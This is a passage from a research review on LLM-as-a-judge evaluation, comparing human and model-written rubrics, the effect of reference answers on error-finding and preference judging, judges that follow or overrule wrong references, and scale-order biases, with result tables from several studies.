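A comparison of human and model-written rubrics unfairly favors the human ones if it treats their verdicts as correct. The correlations that Dhole and Agichtein report have this problem because they compare scores from model-written rubrics with scores from physicians' rubrics. They measure how well a model imitates the physicians and cannot establish whether its rubrics are better or worse than theirs.

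RubricBench avoids this direct dependence because its verdicts came from earlier datasets and its annotators wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers. But the annotators may have shared assumptions with the people who gave the verdicts. In the savings example, some users would prefer an estimate at 3%, as long as the answer clearly stated the assumption. The human rubric forbids any guess, which fits the verdict but is partly a matter of taste.

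The learned rubrics from Sun and colleagues suggest that knowing such preferences helps a great deal. No person wrote these rubrics, but they drew on thousands of human preferences and nearly matched the human rubrics. The training data included HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared text with the test, but this would not remove habits the human labellers had in common.

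Still, the human rubrics probably do more than pass on the same preferences. The learned and human rubrics led to different results on 27% of the pairs, and when they differed, each was right about half the time. In one case, a user asked for help polishing a personal statement. The learned rubric favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required a revised text.

A rubric can help a judge even when the human graders have not used it. For the shortlist proofs in *RefGrader*, the graders had only a general four-level scale, and the derived rubrics still reduced the judge's error. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking scheme with a new one, the judge kept some of the benefit, but less than half. Neither test compares rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. A fairer comparison than RubricBench's would use randomly chosen answers and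 have separate groups of people write the rubrics and give the verdicts.

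## Reference answers where many answers are acceptable

A rubric can describe many good answers, but a reference answer is only one of them. This hardly matters for a finance question, where every correct response has to reach the same total. But two good summaries of a news article may not share a single sentence. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how useful a reference is for such tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a reference summary made a judge much worse at finding errors. Shi and colleagues found that references made judges better at choosing between two answers to open-ended requests.

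### Finding errors in news summaries

The summaries in the first study come from a dataset introduced in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), in which people labelled the factual errors in 2,250 model-written summaries. The study's researchers, from the company Hosho, used 310 of these summaries, which contain 320 sentences with an error and 312 without. Each article also has a human-written summary, which served as the reference.

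The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each summary three times and listed the errors it found. A complaint counted if it came up in at least one reading. The conditions differed only in the material shown with the summary.

The main measure is again balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. Flagging every sentence would give a precision of 0.51.

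| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195. When the judge also had the reference, that gain fell to 0.035, a loss of 82%. The loss was 74% when measured by balanced accuracy. With the reference, the judge found about 28 more errors but also flagged about 120 more correct sentences. Two more runs of both reference conditions gave almost the same results.

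Some results depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints, which it wrote in its own words, to the labelled errors. A strict method looked for overlap with the text the judge quoted, and a lenient one, used for the table, had a small language model decide whether a complaint matched an error. With both methods, the judge's balanced accuracy was slightly lower with only the reference than with nothing. But the rise in flagged correct sentences from 80% to 85% was statistically significant only with the strict method (p = 0.047, against 0.133 with the lenient one). The safest reading is that the reference alone did not help. The paper reports the 82% loss only for the lenient method.

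The choice of method mattered more on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages. With the lenient method, showing the judge those passages raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91%. With the strict method, the share fell from 95% to 92%, because a judge that quoted most of an answer got credit even when its complaint was about something else. No person checked either method's decisions.

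### Why correct sentences look wrong

The researchers attribute this to differences in what acceptable summaries include. Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed for repairs, that the work will cost 2 million pounds and that a ferry will run until March. The reference mentions the closure and the cost, and the candidate summary mentions the closure and the ferry. The ferry sentence is correct, but the reference doesn't support it, so a judge that checks the summary against the reference reports an error.

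This explains the result with the reference alone, but a judge that also has the article could look up the ferry there. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that it often doesn't because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article. The judge with both texts did behave more like the judge with only the reference than the one with only the article. It flagged 70% of correct sentences, which is 15 points from the reference-only figure and 39 points from the article-only figure. The judge that penalised harmless differences from a model solution in the KAUST exams made a similar mistake.

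When the researchers gave the judge the passages for a different RAGTruth question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. The judge apparently treats a claim as a likely error when whatever text it has doesn't support the claim.

Some of the references may also have been faulty. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on checking summaries, notes that reference summaries in the two news collections behind FRANK sometimes contain facts not in the article. One gives a politician's first name and party post, which the writer must have known from elsewhere. The Hosho researchers treated every reference as correct and report no check for such additions.

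### Questions with one correct answer

In the same researchers' test on 500 questions, a reference helped the judge more than background knowledge did. The questions came from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs a correct answer to each question with an invented one, and the judge assessed each answer separately.

| Shown with the question and answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
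|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Background knowledge | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

Here the reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 even when the judge already had the background knowledge. The researchers conclude that a reference helps when it specifies the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many acceptable answers.

They also warn that part of the gain comes from simple matching. The correct answer in each pair repeats the reference, so the judge can accept it without knowing anything about the subject. About nine-tenths of the gain over a judge given neither the reference nor the background knowledge comes from accepting more correct answers. The share of wrong answers flagged is a fairer test, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the background knowledge (85%).

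The starting point was also unusually low. The judge's balanced accuracy was higher, at 0.790, when the researchers showed it the answer without the question. The question may have led the judge to compare the answer with its own mistaken guess, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. Measured from 0.790, the gain from the reference is less than half as large.

When students all write the same correct answer, an examiner can grade by mechanical matching, though a simple program might do that just as well. Matching would probably help less when correct answers are worded differently.

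### Choosing the better of two answers

Shi and colleagues asked a different question, namely whether a judge picks the answer that people preferred. Their 1,385 pairs come from five datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the references for the eleven judges. One dataset consists of summaries written to particular instructions, and another of five kinds of task that Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, had collected. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

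| Dataset | No reference | Reference simply inserted | Reference with instructions on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 83.4 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar, worse answer made to look appealing | 67.8 | 66.3 | 74.9 |
| MT-Bench | 70.9 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 71.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| HREF, five kinds of task | 75.4 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| Average | 73.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |

The middle column comes from the older prompt, which scored 72.3% without a reference. The researchers' prompt tells the judge to "compare how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output" and to mark an answer down for content that goes beyond the reference.

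A second prompt told the judge only to choose the answer more similar to the reference, taking the instruction into account. It reached 77.7%, so judging similarity alone produced about three-quarters of the gain. The caveat about mechanical matching therefore applies here too, although the match is looser because neither answer repeats the reference. The answer people preferred is usually closer to it.

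If one reference is too narrow for an open-ended request, several should work better. The researchers had each judge compare the answers several times, each time with a reference from a different leading model, and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 78.9% on the four datasets other than HREF, and from 74.5% to 75.6% on the summaries. Either a narrow reference does little harm when choosing between two answers, or the models' references were too similar to add much variety.

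### Stronger judges and edited references

The references in the main test came from a model stronger than the judges. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its average accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 86.8% without them. It had also gained nothing from its own references on finance questions it couldn't answer.

To see whether better references would help strong judges, an expert edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for the LLMBar pairs with an appealing wrong answer. The expert did not see the candidate answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the whole set of 319 pairs:

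| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With 23 edited by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 |

All four judges improved, but the test favours the edited references. The researchers chose the 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly with its original references, so new references could hardly have made GPT-4o do worse on them. The results for the other judges are better evidence, though a gain of 1.8 points is only about six pairs. Another table in the paper gives GPT-4o an accuracy of 88.9% with its own references on what appears to be the same set, which would leave no gain. A model wrote the references and a person corrected only a small share of them, although the paper describes them as human-written.

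### Results by type of task

Lyu and colleagues did use references that people had written from scratch. They collected 438 instructions of eleven kinds and compared judges' choices with those of four annotators, who never saw the references. The annotators therefore could not have taken their standard from the references, as they may have in the finance test. Each cell shows agreement with the annotators in per cent, without the reference and then with it:

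| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8 → 73.0 | 63.6 → 67.8 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 66.8 → 73.8 | 69.8 → 70.5 |
| Extracting information | 69.7 → 75.6 | 72.5 → 75.6 |
| Writing, such as a poem | 64.1 → 70.3 | 63.9 → 63.1 |
| Summarising | 68.0 → 66.9 | 61.9 → 64.4 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 → 62.5 | 65.5 → 65.5 |
| Open questions | 58.5 → 55.3 | 57.1 → 58.8 |
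| Checking facts | 69.0 → 64.0 | 61.5 → 64.3 |
| All eleven tasks | 66.2 → 67.9 | 64.8 → 66.4 |

Llama's results mostly fit the idea that a reference answer helps only when it determines which answers are acceptable. With references, Llama improved most on questions about a given text and did worse on brainstorming, open questions and summaries. But it also gained six points on writing tasks, where a reference poem is just one of many possible poems. GPT-4 Turbo's results fit the pattern less closely, and it improved on summaries. With about 40 instructions per task, changes of two or three points may be due to chance.

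The main result from Shi and colleagues, a gain of 7.3 points on HREF, covers only five of the eleven kinds of task: classification, questions about a text, extraction, writing and rewriting. Llama had gained from human references on all five. The researchers left out brainstorming and open questions partly because they are more subjective, and summaries because another of their datasets covered them. These choices are reasonable, but the gain is weak evidence about the most open-ended requests.

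### Training a model with its own judgments

Shi and colleagues wanted better judges mainly for training models. A program can check a mathematics answer but not advice or an essay, and collecting human preferences is expensive. They tested whether a model could use references to judge its own answers and learn from those judgments.

DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, first wrote references for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about 40 dollars. The smaller model was trained to imitate these references. It then wrote five answers to each instruction and compared all ten possible pairs, with the reference in the prompt. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

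The researchers used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 / 27.1 | 14.4 / 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Then its own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
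| Then its own verdicts, with references | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| Then verdicts of a separate reward model | 73.9 / 58.6 | 66.8 / 72.2 |

Giving the models references when they judged answers added 2.3 to 5.6 points, much less than the 11.6 to 16.3 points they gained by learning from their own verdicts made without references. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Still, self-judging with references did about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model that other researchers had trained specifically to score answers.

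The references also improved the result when they came from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. Llama then scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard with references in the judging step, compared with 42.6 and 41.7 without them.

Language models judge both benchmarks, so part of the improvement could come from imitating a style that such judges score highly. Both models gained substantially on coding and mathematics, but Qwen gained less on creative tasks. The researchers suggest that using a reference well is harder on open-ended tasks and takes more prior training than Qwen had received.

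### Error-finding and preference

The results most likely conflict because the two studies gave their judges different tasks. Suppose a judge deducts a point for every statement that isn't in the reference, and two correct summaries each contain three such statements. Both summaries lose three points, so the judge's preference between them doesn't change. If the same judge had to list the errors in both summaries, it would report six that don't exist.

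Shi and colleagues also had judges score answers one at a time. On the summaries, the eleven open models' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.4% with a reference. Accuracy here meant giving the preferred summary the higher score, so a reference that made a judge too harsh on every summary would not lower this figure. The result therefore doesn't show that a reference is safe to use when deciding whether a summary passes.

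Similarity to a good reference answer is also better evidence that a reply does what the user asked than that a summary is factually accurate. A reply that does what the user asked is likely to be closer to the reference than one that doesn't, even if many other replies would have been good. But a factual error in a summary may be a single wrong name in a sentence that otherwise resembles the reference.

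False complaints can make responses worse when a system acts on them. In another test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, models revised their responses using complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. This test did not involve references, but the judge's main fault was again that it objected to things that were correct.

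Whether the judge has a source document is a less convincing explanation, because references also improved the judges' choices on InstruSum, where the items include one. The argument for it is that in the news test, the article determines whether a sentence is correct, and the reference distracts the judge from it. Most requests in the preference datasets have no source document, so a reference may be the only outside information the judge has.

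The instructions for using the reference probably matter too. The Hosho prompts differed between conditions only in the added material, and the paper does not print them, so it is unclear what the judge was told about using the reference. The successful prompt from the preference study would not have helped, because it discourages content that goes beyond the reference and would count against the correct ferry sentence. An instruction for finding errors should instead explain that the reference is one acceptable summary and that only the article can show a sentence to be wrong. The flexible instructions for olympiad proofs similarly told judges to accept other valid methods, but the Hosho researchers did not test an instruction of this kind.

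The news result also comes from a single judge, which already flagged 80% of correct sentences when it had only the summary. Counting a sentence as flagged if any of three readings flagged it made this worse. A judge that flags fewer correct sentences might handle an extra reference better.

### When a mismatch is not an error

Even factual questions often have more acceptable answers than the reference contains. For *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, annotators labelled 400 answers from a question-answering dataset by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. A mismatch with the reference is therefore much weaker evidence of whether an answer is correct than a match is.

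The researchers built a grader, FactForm, around this difference. It normally accepts an answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, the judge uses a short note of Wikipedia facts that a language model prepares from the question without seeing the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers fell short of full marks by 0.082 on average with FactForm, compared with 0.198 for a judge that made a yes-or-no decision using only the references. But FactForm was also more lenient with wrong answers, raising their average score from 0.027 to 0.073.

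*RevisEval* (2024) proposes fitting the reference to each answer. A language model revises the candidate answer, and the judge then uses the revised version as its reference. The revision should leave a correct summary with an unusual choice of facts almost unchanged, so the judge would have no reason to object to that choice. But the method depends on the revising model to recognise errors. If it misses a wrong figure, the same figure will appear in the reference.

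## Reference answers that contradict what the judge believes

A reference answer can contradict what a judge learned in training. The judges in *No Free Labels* usually followed subtly wrong references. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that many judges ignore a reference when it conflicts with a well-known fact. Some rejected answers that plainly matched the reference.

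### Four pairings with known verdicts

The researchers took about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, and a language model wrote one candidate answer to match each reference.

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor.

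| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The last two verdicts are wrong about the book, but the judge only has to check whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference. The grading prompt defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it. Some prompts are more explicit, such as the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which includes the instruction "Do not rely on external knowledge."

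Following the reference matters when a fact has changed since the judge was trained. If a country has elected a new prime minister since then, a judge that grades from memory will fail every answer that names the right person. Following the reference also matters in tests that use invented facts to check whether a model relies on the text it was given.

The researchers made two main kinds of swap. A random swap used the answer to another question in the same set, matched by type (a person for a person, a number for a number). For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers when the correct answer is volcanoes.

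### How the judges failed

The table gives results in per cent for eight of the thirteen judge models on SciQ with random swaps, where most judges did worst. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references into its two pairings.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Conflicting answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
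| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had an accuracy of about 50% because they rejected nearly every answer, not because they were guessing. A judge that rejects every answer would score exactly 50%. Both models rejected answers like "Bing Russell", which matched the reference, as well as answers like "Shere Khan", which they rejected for not matching it.

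The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B made the opposite mistake. It accepted most answers that matched the reference, but also 76% of those that contradicted the reference but were true in the real world. Its overall accuracy is close to that of the ordinary Qwen3-4B, but it would make a candidate model's score much too high, whereas the ordinary version would make it much too low.

Random swaps on SciQ are an extreme test. Only four of the 1,000 answers are names of people, and many are general scientific terms, so a random replacement can easily turn the candidate answer into nonsense. A judge may reject it for that reason alone. Plausible swaps are closer to an outdated reference, and they lowered accuracy less. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and from 98.0% to 89.6% on FreshQA. Every judge except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lost at most 5.8 points on the three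 sets other than SciQ.

### Whether stored knowledge is the cause

To test whether the judges' own beliefs caused these errors, Lee and colleagues ran a control using only questions on which the judge disagreed with the original reference, and replaced that reference with the judge's own answer. For example, when asked for a word for the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism".

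On NQ-Open, accuracy was nearly the same with the original and swapped references. The researchers conclude that judges can grade against a swapped reference when it matches their stored knowledge, and that conflict with that knowledge causes the failures.

The control shows that swapping a reference is not harmful in itself. But it also reverses the conflict, because the judge now disagrees with the *original* reference. If any disagreement were enough to make a judge ignore a reference, accuracy would have been clearly lower with the original references than with the swapped ones, but it was not. The judges were probably less sure of their answers to these questions, which they had mostly got wrong, and some of the answers are close in meaning. So how strongly a judge holds a belief seems to matter more than whether it disagrees with the reference.

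Two other results fit this reading. Accuracy fell further when the swapped reference named a famous person than an obscure one. A judge has good reason to reject a reference saying that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man, but little reason to reject one that names an unfamiliar person. On FreshQA, the drop was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. This is reassuring, because a reference is most likely to be newer than the judge when the fact changes quickly.

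It would also explain why judges so readily accept what they are shown in *Judges Follow the Reference*, where they check values they have no prior beliefs about, such as a rental car's identification number. When the prompt showed a wrong value and omitted the text containing the correct one, four judges scored the correct value higher only 27 to 40% of the time.

### Larger models, reasoning and better prompts

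Lee and colleagues call the weakness a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models and that better prompts do not remove. Their results support this for models that do not reason before answering. On SciQ with random swaps, accuracy fell by 42 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 58 points for the 72B version.

The claim does not hold for the reasoning models. The drop was 40 points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B but only 14 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. GPT-5, one of the strongest judges in the study, also reasons before it answers, and it lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets with either kind of swap.

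The researchers tried prompt-based fixes only on GPT-4o, one of the judges most affected. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when they swapped the reference.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 9.2 |
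| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning, majority of several verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction helped a little everywhere. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random ones on SciQ. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the candidate that matched the reference. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found the same kind of reasoning in all of them. Because they picked only such cases, this shows how the failure happens but not how often.

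Telling GPT-4o to reason is evidently not the same as using a model trained to reason. The trained models may be better at keeping the grading task separate from the question, but the experiment did not test this.

### Newer judges and incomplete records

Judges from late 2025 and 2026 can also rely too much on a supplied source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a conflict between two parts of the prompt. The judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that was still in force. Each prompt contained the titles, dates and summaries of an older and a newer standard, and most also had a line from a record of which standards had replaced which.

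The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 answers that cited these standards each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
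| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none. When the line was changed from "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded", the judges still missed errors they had caught without the record. A warning that the record might omit replacements led three judges to catch most of those errors again, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, compared with none before the warning. The warning apparently made the judges disregard the record, even where it was right.

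These judges followed a source that GPT-4o might have ignored in the Mowgli test, but they had much weaker evidence against it. They had to infer a replacement from two similar summaries, whereas the enemy in *The Jungle Book* is common knowledge. The result therefore does not show that newer judges would accept an absurd reference.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) comes closer to testing stored knowledge in recent judges. Models wrote texts from data that contradicted real facts, and judges scored how faithful the texts were to the data. On the same texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview lowered its scores for the counterfactual cases by 0.177 points and Kimi K3 by only 0.049. The effect is small for both, but its size clearly depends on the judge. Checking DeepSeek's overall agreement with human annotators, which was good, would not have revealed the difference.

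### The order of a rubric, its labels and the score of a reference

Judges also have biases in how they use a scale, which can shift scores even when the rubric's meaning stays the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) started with a rubric that described scores 1 to 5 in ascending order, without a reference answer, and then changed one feature at a time. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, with the average change in points across all answers in brackets.

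| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 to 1 | 24% (0.29) | 46% (0.53) |
| Descriptions in random order | 23% (0.27) | 35% (0.40) |
| Letters instead of numbers | 18% (0.21) | 31% (0.35) |
| Roman numerals | 17% (0.19) | 33% (0.38) |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 added | 46% (0.56) | 36% (0.44) |

Most of the changed scores moved by a single point. For GPT-4o, changing the order and labels altered the correlation with the target scores by at most 0.03, so these changes matter more for one student's mark than for a comparison of many answers. Qwen3-8B was less stable, and its correlations moved by more than 0.05.

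A reference gives the judge new information, so the last row is not evidence of bias in the same sense. GPT-4o and most of the other judges agreed most closely with human scores when the reference had a score of 5. When the reference had a lower score, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give marks closer to that score. But the researchers had models write a new, worse answer for each lower score, so both the text and the number changed. A test that attached different scores to the same text would show the effect of the number alone.

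Li and colleagues suggest unconventional formats, such as a descending order, for stronger judges, but a later study makes this look risky as a general rule. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each of the five positions. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

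Changing only the order of the descriptions altered which answer scored highest on 15 to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over several random orders reduces the problem, even if no one knows which way a judge is biased. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that averaging over ten did.

### Obeying a wrong reference or ignoring a right one

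Always following the reference repeats its errors, but overruling it can add the judge's own, so the better policy depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose 5% of the references are wrong, the judge would answer 30% of the questions wrongly, and the two kinds of error are independent. In 1,000 questions, the judge would be right and the reference wrong on 35, while the reference would be right and the judge wrong on 285. Always using the judge's answer would do far more harm than good, though overruling the reference only when the judge's confidence is very high might still help.

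References are sometimes much worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, cites findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong and that 62% of a sample of database questions have annotation errors. A strong judge that never questioned references like these would make many avoidable mistakes.

A judge's own errors can be harder to notice, because they may be concentrated in one kind of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge without reference answers rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the other capitals of former states it had known, but this loss was not visible in its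 overall accuracy or refusal rate.

When the judge had reference answers, Llama lost none of these capitals. That judge was also less strict, which accounts for part of the difference. But without references, the same judge at its normal strictness accepted so many wrong answers that Llama did not learn when to refuse.

The judge and the reference can also both be right, as with the incomplete references described earlier. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, where the judge accepted an answer that was correct for a different reading of the question.

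A judge could report such conflicts separately, so that a person can check the reference. Shah and colleagues tried this by adding a code for a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations and almost never for correct ones, but none of the other three judges used it for more than three of the outdated ones.
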